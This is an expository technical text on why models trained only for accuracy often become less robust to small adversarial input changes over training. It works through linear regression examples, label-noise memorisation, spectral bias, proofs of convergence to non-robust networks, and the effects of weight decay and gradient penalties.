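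The learning-rate result complicates comparisons between early and late checkpoints. On a standard schedule, the two differ in both learning rate and training time, and either could cause a drop in robust accuracy. Training at a constant rate would help to separate these causes, but not completely, because large steps may keep a network from fitting faint patterns at all. In that case, the network could learn the non-robust features only after the learning rate was cut. Benz and colleagues found limited evidence of this. With a higher initial learning rate, gradient similarity was higher early in training and lower at the end.

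## A linear model in which robust error falls and then rises

Training can make even a linear regression less robust, including when the data contain no noise and the model cannot overfit. Every quantity in the regression has an exact formula, so a reader can follow the whole course of training with a calculator.

Regression predicts a number instead of a class, so its performance is measured by error, where lower is better, rather than by accuracy. The clean error is the average squared error on unaltered inputs, and the robust error is the average squared error after the most damaging change to each input that the budget allows.

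### The model and the attack

Each input consists of independent features $x_i$, normally distributed with mean zero and variance $v_i$. The target is an exact weighted sum of them, $y = \sum_i w_i^* x_i$. The model predicts $\sum_i w_i x_i$, starts with every weight at zero, and trains on unlimited data. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then changes each weight separately. If it minimises half the expected squared error,

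$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = v_i\,(w_i^* - w_i) \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i(t) = w_i^*\left(1 - e^{-v_i t}\right)$$

The speed at which a weight is learned depends only on the variance of its feature. A weight on a feature with variance 1 covers 63% of the distance to its true value by t = 1, while a weight on a feature with variance 0.01 takes until t = 100.

Before any attack, the prediction is off by $r = \sum_i (w_i - w_i^*)x_i$. This residual is normally distributed with variance

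$$s^2 = \sum_i v_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

which is also the clean error. An attacker with an L-infinity budget ε can move every feature by up to ε, and does most damage by moving each one in whichever direction makes the residual larger. The total shift is $a = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, so the size of the error grows from |r| to |r| + a. Squaring this and averaging, with $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$ as the average of |r|, gives

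$$\text{robust error} = s^2 + 2as\sqrt{2/\pi} + a^2$$

*Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) derives this formula for attacks measured in any norm. The norm affects only how *a* depends on the weights.

Training from zero reduces s and increases a. Whether robust error rises or falls depends on which of them changes faster.

### A worked example

Suppose the data have one strong feature, with variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and 100 weak features, each with variance 0.01 and a true weight of 0.3. The strong feature contributes 1 to the target's variance of 1.09, and the weak features together contribute the other 0.09. The attacker's budget is 0.05, which is a twentieth of the strong feature's standard deviation and half of each weak feature's.

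| Time t | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Clean error | Attacker's shift a | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.009 | 0.087 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.081 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.033 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.0002 | 1.48 | 2.21 |

Until about t = 3, the model mostly learns the strong feature. Learning it removes nearly all of the clean error and lets the attacker shift the prediction by only 0.05, so robust error falls with clean error, to a minimum of 0.139.

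After that, only the weak features are left to learn. Between t = 3 and t = 300, the clean error falls from 0.087 to almost zero, while the robust error rises about sixteenfold. By the end, nearly all of the robust error comes from the a² term. The attacker can shift any prediction by 1.48, which is more than the target's standard deviation of 1.04.

A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.09 with or without an attack, because its output doesn't depend on the input. From about t = 90 onward, the trained model has a higher error under attack than this constant model. A developer who tracked only the clean error would miss this, because the clean error falls steadily throughout training.

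A model that gave the strong feature its true weight and ignored the weak features would have a clean error of 0.09 and a robust error of 0.116, about the lowest robust error any linear model can reach here. The best checkpoint's robust error is a little higher, at 0.139, because the weights on the weak features have already begun to grow.

### What drives the rise, and what removes it

Learning n weak features of variance v and true weight w\* lowers the clean error by $n v w^{*2}$. It also adds $\varepsilon n w^*$ to the attacker's shift, and the square of that is $\varepsilon^2 n^2 w^{*2}$. The ratio of the second quantity to the first is

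$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 n}{v}$$

In the example, this ratio is 25. It includes the number of features because the attacker can push them all in the same direction. Their effects on the prediction then add up before squaring, whereas the benefits of independent features add up after squaring. The size of the true weights cancels out. The late rise in robust error disappears when the ratio is below 2/π (about 0.64).

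Having fewer weak features can bring the ratio below that. If a single feature with variance 0.01 and a true weight of 3 replaces all 100, the clean error follows the same curve, but the ratio drops to 0.25. The robust error then falls throughout training and ends at 0.04, compared with 2.40 in the original example. Two models with identical learning curves on clean data can therefore show opposite trends in robust error.

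A smaller budget ε has the same effect. With the original 100 weak features, robust error keeps falling throughout training if ε is below about 0.008. At ε = 0.02, robust error still rises, from about 0.11 to 0.38, but the final model is much better than one that always predicts zero.

Switching to an L2 attack with a budget of 0.05 also seems to remove the rise, partly because this attack is much weaker. The fully trained model then has a robust error of only 0.025. Under an L2 attack, the shift is ε times the length of the weight vector, which ends at about 3.2, while the sum of the absolute weights ends at 31. Moving all 101 features by 0.05 produces a change with an L2 length of about 0.5. With an L2 budget of 0.5, robust error again falls, to about 0.51, before climbing to 2.5.

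This example does not depend on mistakes in the training data. Fitting noise is a separate cause of fragility, and *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that it can greatly increase robust error.

### How far early stopping helps

If robust error falls and then rises, stopping at the lowest point looks like a cheap defence. Scetbon and Dohmatob worked out when it succeeds for linear regression with normally distributed features and unlimited data. For L2 attacks, they prove that the fully trained model is the most robust linear model possible as long as

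$$\varepsilon \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\lVert w^*\rVert_2}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^{*2}/v_i}}$$

The sum in the denominator takes this form when the features are independent. In the worked example the threshold is about 0.084, which is why training to the end was best at an L2 budget of 0.05 but a poor choice at 0.5.

Above the threshold, the fully trained model's robust error can exceed the best linear model's by any factor. But for every L2 budget, stopping training at some earlier time keeps the robust error within 1.6862 times the lowest that any linear model can reach. The right time depends on the attacker's budget. The proof compares stopping at time t with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and sets the ridge penalty proportional to 1/t. Earlier work had found that the best defence against L2 attacks is a ridge solution.

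The guarantee doesn't extend to other norms, and Scetbon and Dohmatob give a counterexample with two features. Both have variance 1, and their true weights are $1/\sqrt{m}$ and 1. The attacker can change the first feature by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$ but the second by only $\varepsilon/\sqrt{m}$ (the exact constraint limits a weighted length that combines the two changes). As m grows, the first feature contributes almost nothing to the target, but the attacker can still use it to shift the prediction by ε. A model that ignored this feature would have a robust error close to zero.

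Gradient flow never produces that model. Both features have the same variance, so it learns them at the same speed, and every checkpoint combines them in the same proportion. No stopping time separates the useful feature from the fragile one, and the best checkpoint can be worse than the best linear model by an arbitrarily large factor. The same failure can occur under L-infinity attacks when many features have equal variance.

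Early stopping therefore relies on the fragile features happening to be the ones the model learns slowly. The worked example was built to have this property. Giving each feature its own learning rate could remove this dependence. For independent features and any of the usual Lp norms, a suitable choice of rates and stopping time comes within a factor of 1.1124 of the best robust error, but the rates have to be chosen with the attack in mind.

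### When high accuracy requires fragile features

In the worked example, the model must use the weak features to bring its clean error to zero. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification task with the same conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

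A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all d weak features has mean ηy and variance 1/d. If η is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$, the sign of this average matches the label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η = 0.03 is enough. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, which is 0.06 in this example, can shift each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. The sign of the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time.

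Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy at that budget is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

An attacked example with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier must give both the same answer, so whenever it gets the unaltered one right, it gets the attacked one wrong. Attacked examples of this kind are p/(1 − p) times as common as their unaltered counterparts, or 19 times when p is 0.95. A classifier that is 99% accurate can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

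The bound applies to every checkpoint, so robust accuracy would have to collapse during training if the model first relied on the strong feature and then reached 99% clean accuracy. Gradient descent on this task never goes through that first stage. One small step from zero weights sets each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label, which is 0.9 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each of the 10,000 weak ones. In the resulting score, the strong feature counts for 0.9, while the weak ones together contribute 9 on average toward the correct class, with a standard deviation of 3. The model is therefore more than 99% accurate after a single step, but the attack changes the weak features' average contribution from 9 to −9.

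These weak features all move with the label, so their sum varies a lot and gradient descent learns it quickly. In the worked example, the weak features are independent of one another, so gradient descent must learn each one separately. When gradient descent learns fragile features quickly, as it does here, the model is fragile from the start instead of becoming fragile later in training.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits. As they let the classifiers use features less and less correlated with the label, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This supports their description of the data, but they varied the set of features, not the length of training.

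### Frequencies and kernels in neural networks

There is good evidence that neural networks, which have no fixed list of features and variances, also learn some components of a function much faster than others. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 over the interval from 0 to 1. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. The norms of its weight matrices grew as it fitted the higher frequencies.

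Frequency here means how quickly the output changes as the input moves, not how finely detailed a picture is, so it is directly connected to robustness. Moving the input by 0.01 takes the wave of frequency 50 from its peak to its trough, but lowers the wave of frequency 5 from its peak by only about 5% of its height. A network that adds fast waves late in training therefore adds components that a small change in the input can reverse, much like the weak features in the linear model.

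Rahaman and colleagues didn't attack their networks, however, and their results on sine waves may not hold for photographs. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found the same bias in image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also found that training changes that improved CIFAR-10 accuracy tended to produce higher frequencies overall but lower ones close to the examples of each class. A small attack stays close to an example, so higher frequencies elsewhere needn't help the attacker.

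Kernel theory gives a closer match to the linear model. For an extremely wide network trained on squared error with a small learning rate η, Tsilivis and Kempe use the known formula for the prediction at time t:

$$f_t(x) = \Theta(x,\mathcal{X})^{\top}\,\Theta^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta\Theta t}\right)\mathcal{Y}$$

Along a direction of Θ with eigenvalue $λ_i$, the factor in brackets becomes $1 - e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, which is the formula for $w_i(t)$ with an eigenvalue in place of a variance. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that neural networks learn each direction separately, at a rate set by its eigenvalue.

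Tsilivis and Kempe used the formula to predict how such a network fails, computing adversarial examples without looking at the trained weights. In wide two-layer networks, these examples lowered accuracy about as much as attacks that used the network's own gradients, throughout training. This result and their finding that directions with large eigenvalues tend to be robust make the linear account fairly convincing for very wide networks.

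The linear model is less convincing for ordinary networks, whose kernel changes during training. In a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the kernel kept growing late in standard training, and its norm became orders of magnitude larger than under adversarial training. In the linear model, this would amount to changing the variances during training. Keeping only the strong feature works well in the linear model, but the same remedy failed for the kernel features described earlier.

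### Proofs that training misses a robust network

In both the linear example and the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier cannot be both accurate and robust, but this may not be true of real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that in standard image collections, pictures from different classes are far enough apart that a classifier could be both. If so, fragility on these images is at least partly due to the training method.

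*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that training can produce a non-robust network even when a robust one exists. The networks have two layers and use the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The training inputs have $d$ dimensions, a length of $\sqrt{d}$ and little correlation with one another. In the robust network, each neuron responds to just one training example, and flipping one of the network's answers takes a change to the input of length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. Gradient flow, however, converges to a network in which one fixed change of a much smaller length, proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$ for $m$ training examples, flips the answers on all of them.

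A simplified case shows where the gap comes from. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 dimensions and fall into 100 clusters whose centres have length 100 and are at right angles to each other. A linear classifier can use the sum of the centres as its weights, with each centre given a plus or minus sign for its class and the total scaled so that the score is 1 at the centre of a positive cluster. This score is sensitive to changes along all 100 directions, so an attacker can combine small changes along each of them and bring it to zero with a total change of length 10. In a network with one neuron per cluster, only one neuron is active near each centre. Small changes along the other 99 directions then don't help the attacker, and flipping the answer takes a change of length about 50.

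The proof by Vardi and colleagues covers only training examples, and it limits either their total number or, in a second version, the number closest to the decision boundary. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes much of this restriction. It shows that, for data that form k clusters, gradient flow converges to a network that classifies new examples well but can be fooled by a change of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$, and that making the network wider doesn't prevent this.

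Both results concern the limit of infinitely long training. They rely on a theorem that once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the weight vector converges to a certain kind of solution, and they show that every solution of that kind is fragile. They do not show that robustness declines during training, because robust accuracy could have been high earlier and then fallen, or it could have been low as soon as the network learned to classify.

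Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, do analyse the training path on similar data. They prove that, over a long but finite stretch of training, each neuron's weights are close to an average of the cluster centres in its class, so the network behaves like the summing classifier above. Throughout that stretch, clean accuracy is nearly perfect and robust accuracy is nearly zero for input changes of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$. The theorem doesn't cover the steps before that stretch, so it gives no evidence of an earlier robust stage.

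Li and colleagues propose training with a separate label for each cluster instead of one label for each of the two classes. Gradient descent then learns the centres individually, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands changes of length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, although the proof requires many more training steps. They tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by merging the ten classes into two groups of five. Networks trained with all ten labels distinguished the two groups more robustly than networks trained with only two labels. The images and the final task were the same, so what accuracy-only training learns, and how fragile it is, depends partly on how finely people have labelled the data.

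In other settings, the endpoint of training is robust. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and +1. Gradient descent converges to the most robust decision boundary, which is at 0. The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant set by the starting weights and whose denominator grows like ln t, where t is the number of steps. Its distance from 0 therefore shrinks only like 1/ln t, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to about a million.

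## Fitting the last training examples and the steepness of the learned function

Late in training, a classifier gets most of its training examples right, and most of the remaining loss comes from a few that are rare, ambiguous or mislabelled. Suppose a model gives the training label a probability of 0.999 on 9,900 of 10,000 examples and only 0.01 on the other 100. The 9,900 examples add about 10 to the total cross-entropy loss, while the 100 add about 460, so further training mostly fits that 1% of the data.

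To fit an example whose neighbours have a different label, the model must change its answer over a short distance, so an attacker can change the answer by slightly altering the input. This fragility comes from individual examples, whereas in the linear model it came from weak features that were learned late and held across the whole dataset.

### Narrow bumps around mislabelled points

Suppose 10,000 training points are scattered at random between 0 and 1. The correct label is the same everywhere, but 100 of the points are mislabelled. A classifier can fit all 10,000 labels by giving the correct answer everywhere except in a bump one millionth wide around each mislabelled point. Together, the bumps cover 0.01% of the interval, so the clean test error is only 0.01%.

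An attacker who can move an input by ε = 0.005 can reach a given bump from any point within 0.005 of it, a stretch of length 0.01. Ignoring the ends of the interval, a random test point is out of reach of one bump with probability 0.99, and of all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The attack therefore succeeds on about 63% of test points. The table shows the effect of fitting the mislabelled points one after another.

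| Mislabelled points fitted | Training accuracy | Clean test error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.005% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.01% | 63.4% |

Nearly two thirds of the test points become vulnerable while training accuracy gains its last percentage point.

More data makes this worse. With 100,000 points and the same 1% of wrong labels, there are 1,000 bumps, and almost every test point is within reach of one. More dimensions have the opposite effect. On a square, an attacker who can move both coordinates by up to 0.005 can reach each bump from an area of 0.0001, so 100 bumps expose only about 1% of test points. In three dimensions they expose about 0.01%, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Bumps around mislabelled images can therefore explain the fragility of image classifiers only if networks fit each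 of these images by changing their output over a much larger region than necessary.

### Label noise in image classifiers

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this example. They assume that much of the data lies in a limited number of small balls, each containing a single class. Once the training set is large enough that every ball contains a mislabelled example, any classifier that fits all the labels is vulnerable throughout those balls.

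They then tested the idea on a simple task. They took one 0 and one 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to these two. They flipped a share of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers. With little pixel noise, the images were so alike that the network couldn't fit the wrong labels, and its error stayed low both on clean images and under attack. With more pixel noise, the network fitted every label. In one such setting, clean test error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise, while error under a strong PGD attack jumped. Wrong labels therefore did little harm until the network could memorise them, although the pixel noise also differed between these conditions.

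The timing is also consistent with this explanation. By iteration 20, the network had fitted the correctly labelled images but not the mislabelled ones. By iteration 160 it had fitted both, and the attack found many more adversarial examples. In the network's last layer before the output, most of these lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. Sanyal and colleagues also randomised some labels in the full MNIST dataset, and again found that error under attack grew much faster with label noise than error on unaltered images did.

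Their evidence from adversarial training is weaker than it first appears, because the adversarially trained network still memorised most of the random labels. After they randomised 15% of the MNIST labels, a standard network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 labels were random, and the adversarially trained network must have fitted roughly 8,000 of them.

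A correctly labelled but unusual image, such as a cat of a rare breed, poses the same problem for the network as a mislabelled one, because in both cases nearby images have a different label. Memorising the rare cat helps the network classify similar cats in the test set. Sanyal and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 images an adversarially trained network failed to fit were more unusual than average for their class, and they argue that this partly explains its lower clean accuracy. In a two-dimensional task with coloured circles of different sizes, standard networks classified even the smallest circles correctly but left very thin margins around many of them. Adversarially trained networks did not fit the small circles but kept wider margins around the rest.

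Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about single-class balls. Let η be the share of wrong labels, N the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover some region, and μ the share of the data in that region. If the number of training examples m satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an error of at least μ/4 under attacks with budget ρ. On the unit interval with ρ = 0.005, N is 200. With 1% of labels wrong and δ = 0.05, the theorem needs about 1.4 million examples to guarantee an error of 25%, whereas the narrow bumps produced 63% with 10,000. The guarantee is therefore cautious even in one dimension.

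The theorem is too weak to be useful for images. By Paleka and Sanyal's rough calculation, it would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ training images to explain an effect that experiments on MNIST had already shown with 50,000. A better proof can't close this gap without further assumptions, because they construct data on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions for which some classifier fits 1.01ᵈ noisy examples and is still robust almost everywhere. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, this is about 19 trillion examples.

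The harm seen in experiments must therefore come partly from how networks fill in the space between examples. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that lie on a line in a plane. A classifier can fit a mislabelled point with a T-shaped region whose narrow stem touches the line only at that point, while its wide head lies just above many correctly labelled neighbours. Clean accuracy hardly suffers because no data lie off the line, but a small upward shift moves any of those neighbours into the wrong region. If networks behave this way, one wrong label can do much more damage than it would if the network fitted it with a narrow bump.

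Most of these experiments flip labels at random, but people make mistakes differently. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks until they fitted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by human annotators, whose majority votes were wrong on about 9% and 40% of images. They also trained networks on the original labels and on labels with the same rate of random errors. On both datasets, random errors reduced accuracy under PGD attack more than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

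A likely reason is that people mostly mislabel unusual images. Networks tend to get these images wrong unless they train on them, and few test images lie near them for an attacker to exploit. If human errors in 9% of labels barely change robustness, the much rarer mistakes in the original CIFAR-10 labels are unlikely to be a main cause of the fragility of ordinary networks. Memorising rare but correctly labelled images may still contribute.

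### When overfitting is harmless only on clean data

"Benign overfitting" occurs when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data well. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that such a model can be extremely fragile even when the true function is robust. They studied linear regression with more features than examples, using the model that fits every training value with the shortest possible weight vector. Gradient descent from zero weights converges to this model.

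The mechanism depends on a long tail of features with tiny variances. Let T be the sum of those variances, n the number of training examples and σ² the variance of the noise in the training values. The tail parts of different examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so the model can absorb the noise in each example by adding a small multiple of that example's own tail to its weights. The added weights have a squared length of about

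$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{T}$$

The memorised noise mostly cancels on a new example, adding only about $n\sigma^2/R$ to the clean error. Here R is the effective number of tail features, defined as T² divided by the sum of the squared variances.

In a hypothetical case with 10,000 examples, a noise variance of 0.01 and a million tail features of variance 10⁻⁶ each, T is 1 and R is a million. The memorised noise adds only 0.0001 to the clean error. But the added weights have a length of 10, so an attacker who changes the input by an L2 distance of 0.1 can shift the prediction by 1.

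Hao and Zhang prove that, as n grows, the clean error of this model can go to zero while its error under attack goes to infinity for any fixed budget. The theorem requires many tail features relative to n, and noise large enough that $n\sigma^2/T$ keeps growing. They prove a similar result for very wide two-layer networks that behave like kernel machines. Both results describe the end of training, so they don't show how robustness changes during training.

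Peng and Yang ask how well any method can do if it must pass within a distance δ of every training value. Their answer doesn't depend on the architecture or the training algorithm. For smooth target functions, the requirement adds the following term to the best achievable error under attack:

$$\int \mathbb{E}\,\max_{i\,:\,\lVert x_i - x\rVert \le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx$$

Here r is the attack budget, $\xi_i$ is the noise in training value i, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. At each input x, the attacker looks for the noisiest training point within reach, as in the example with the bumps. More data puts more points within reach, so the largest noise value among them tends to be larger. With a close fit and a fixed budget, the error eventually grows like the logarithm of the number of points within reach. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.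 A looser fit, with δ growing like the square root of log n, avoids this extra error.

To isolate the effect of fitting in their simulations, they fitted a smooth curve to 80 noisy points, then changed its value only at those points so that it passed within 0.3 of each. Both versions had a clean error of 0.072. Under an attack of size 0.05 on a range from −2 to 2, the smooth curve's error was 0.158 and the altered curve's was 0.489. In another simulation, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points lowered the smooth method's error under attack from 0.191 to 0.121. The same increase raised the error of a method that fits every point exactly from 1.233 to 2.246.

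Peng and Yang also tracked a neural network as it learned to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower, using records of 392 cars. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its clean error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its error under an attack of a tenth of each input's range rose from 1.313 to 3.042. These are medians over 100 random splits of the data, and the last figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 1.2. Error under attack was lowest at epoch 20 and clean error at epoch 30, so stopping at the best clean error would have kept most of the robustness. The learning rate stayed constant, so the rise can't be due to learning-rate cuts, which complicate comparisons of image checkpoints. But the rise is partly ordinary overfitting, because clean error also got worse, whereas an image classifier's clean accuracy usually keeps improving. The rise under attack was less pronounced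 with all seven predictors instead of two, as we'd expect if extra dimensions spread the training points out.

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that linear classifiers trained on attacked examples can fit noisy labels perfectly and still have nearly optimal error, both on clean data and under moderate attacks. Memorising noise therefore doesn't always make a model fragile, but the result doesn't cover models trained only for accuracy.

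### Exact fits to data without noise

Removing all the noise reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression with exact training values but too few examples to determine the weights. The attacker may only make changes at right angles to the true weight vector θ\*, since these leave the true target the same.

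The robust-error formula from the linear model applies here too, with $\lVert\theta^*-\theta\rVert^2$ as the clean error and $\varepsilon\lVert\theta_\perp\rVert$ as the attacker's shift, where $\theta_\perp$ is the part of the learned weights θ at right angles to θ\*. A ridge penalty shrinks the learned weights, which increases the error along θ\* but can reduce $\theta_\perp$ faster. Clean error is lowest with no penalty because it weights the error along θ\* and the error from $\theta_\perp$ equally. Robust error can be lowest with some penalty because $\theta_\perp$ has more weight in it.

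The effect is modest. With twice as many features as examples, true weights of length 1 and an L2 budget of 0.4, the theory predicts a clean error of 0.500 and a robust error of 0.766 for the exact fit. A ridge penalty of 0.2 raises the clean error to 0.517 and lowers the robust error to 0.746, a reduction of less than 3%.

Hao and Zhang describe the exact fit to noiseless data as always robust. Without noise, the shortest weight vector that fits the data is never longer than the true one, so an attacker can't shift its predictions any further than those of the true function. Donhauser and colleagues instead compare the same model with a penalised one and find the penalised one somewhat more robust. The two findings are compatible because they use different standards of robustness. In this setting, an exact fit to noiseless data does only limited damage, but noise can make the damage grow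 without limit.

Donhauser and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, using 2,000 images. To remove mislabelled and ambiguous digits, they first discarded every image that at least one network had needed more than 100 epochs to fit. They trained the networks only for accuracy, and the best checkpoint was still significantly more robust on test images than the last one. This is direct evidence of a decline in robustness that label noise can't easily explain. However, they selected the best checkpoint by its robustness on the test set, which exaggerates the gap a little. They also cut the learning rate tenfold after 300 epochs.

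### Margin divided by gradient

Steepness gives a more general way to describe these effects. If $z_j(x)$ is the model's score for class j, the margin for an input with correct label y is

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} z_j(x)$$

The model is right when the margin is positive. For a small change δ, $m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x)\cdot\delta$, and the attacker does best by moving against the gradient. To first order, the shortest change that brings the margin to zero has length

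$$\frac{m(x)}{\lVert\nabla m(x)\rVert_2} \;\text{ in L2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{m(x)}{\lVert\nabla m(x)\rVert_1} \;\text{ in L-infinity}$$

As in the linear model, the L-infinity distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute slopes. If a CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 4 and the slope is 0.3 for each of its 3,072 values, the distance is 4/921.6, or about 1.1/255.

Doubling every score doubles the margin to 8 and each slope to 0.6. The distance is still 1.1/255, and the model gives the same answer to every input as before. A steeper function is therefore not necessarily less robust.

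Accuracy-only training can scale scores up in this way because doing so lowers the loss without changing any decision. In a two-class task, the cross-entropy loss is 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.0003 at a margin of 8. Doubling the scores also doubles their input gradient, but the input gradient of the loss shrinks, because it equals the score gradient times the probability of the wrong class. In this example it becomes about 27 times smaller. A researcher who plotted the loss gradient over training might wrongly conclude that the model had become more robust.

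The formula can also overestimate the distance to the nearest boundary. In the example with 100 bumps, the gradient is zero at almost every test point, so the formula gives an infinite distance even when a bump lies 0.003 away. A guarantee must use the steepest slope anywhere in the region around x. If the gradient's length never exceeds L in that region, no change shorter than m(x)/L can alter the answer.

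The smallest L that works over the whole input space is the function's Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, so Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded it from both sides during training. For a lower bound they took the steepest slope at any training example, and for an upper bound they multiplied together the largest possible stretch of each layer. On a small one-dimensional version of MNIST, the bounds grew by these factors between the start and end of training:

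| Width of hidden layers | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 times | 66 times |
| 65,536 | 40 times | 10 times |

The lower bound is more informative than the upper bound. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. On a two-dimensional task that Khromov and Singh could search densely, the steepest slope they found was 144, close to the lower bound of 136 and well below the upper bound of 389. This slope was near the decision boundary, where a steep slope does the most harm. The slopes of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer also grew during training on ImageNet.

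If margins had also grown 63-fold in the narrower network, its distances to the boundary would be about the same as at the start, but we can't tell from the slopes alone whether they did. Networks also start with margins close to zero, so slopes must grow somewhat just to separate the classes. The result that most suggests the boundary moved closer is that slopes also increased when Khromov and Singh trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Squared error pulls the scores toward fixed targets, so the margin of a fitted example can't keep growing, and any later rise in its slope would bring the boundary closer. But the lower bound is a maximum, so a few memorised examples could raise it even if the slopes at most images didn't change.

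### Weight decay, gradient penalties and flat minima

If late steepness causes the decline, limiting it should slow the decline even when the model never trains on attacked examples. The linear model with one strong and 100 weak features allows an exact test. Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. With a penalty of 0.1 times that squared length, added to half the expected squared error, each weight converges to

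$$w_i = \frac{v_i}{v_i + 0.2}\; w_i^*$$

The strong weight ends at 0.83 instead of 1, and each weak weight at 0.014 instead of 0.3. The table compares the fully trained models with and without the penalty, at two L-infinity budgets.

| | Clean error | Robust error, budget 0.05 | Robust error, budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 2.40 | 0.02 |
| Weight decay | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

At the larger budget, weight decay nearly eliminates the late rise in robust error, which falls to about 0.17 and ends at 0.18. At the smaller budget, weight decay makes the model less robust, because the loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of smaller slopes. A test at a single budget could therefore suggest either that such a penalty helps or that it hurts.

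Hao and Zhang prove that, in some settings with noisy data, no ridge penalty gives both a low error under attack and a clean error that shrinks about as fast as it does without a penalty. The proof assumes that the feature variances and the true weights fall off slowly, so the model can't simply drop the features in the tail.

In a linear model, the input gradient of the output is the weight vector, so weight decay and an input-gradient penalty are the same, but in a deep network they differ. Batch normalisation divides out the scale of the weights in the layer before it, so halving those weights doesn't make the function less steep. A penalty on the gradient of the scores is more direct. If it holds the gradient at a fixed length, the model can reduce its cross-entropy loss only by increasing the margin relative to that length, which moves the boundary further away. A penalty on the gradient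 of the loss is easier to satisfy without moving the boundary, because the model can scale up its scores on examples it already classifies correctly.

Benz and colleagues tried a related intervention in a deep network by adding a reward for gradient similarity to training. The reward acted on the direction of the gradients and not their length, so the gain in robust accuracy is evidence that the shape of the function around each image affects robustness, rather than its steepness as such.

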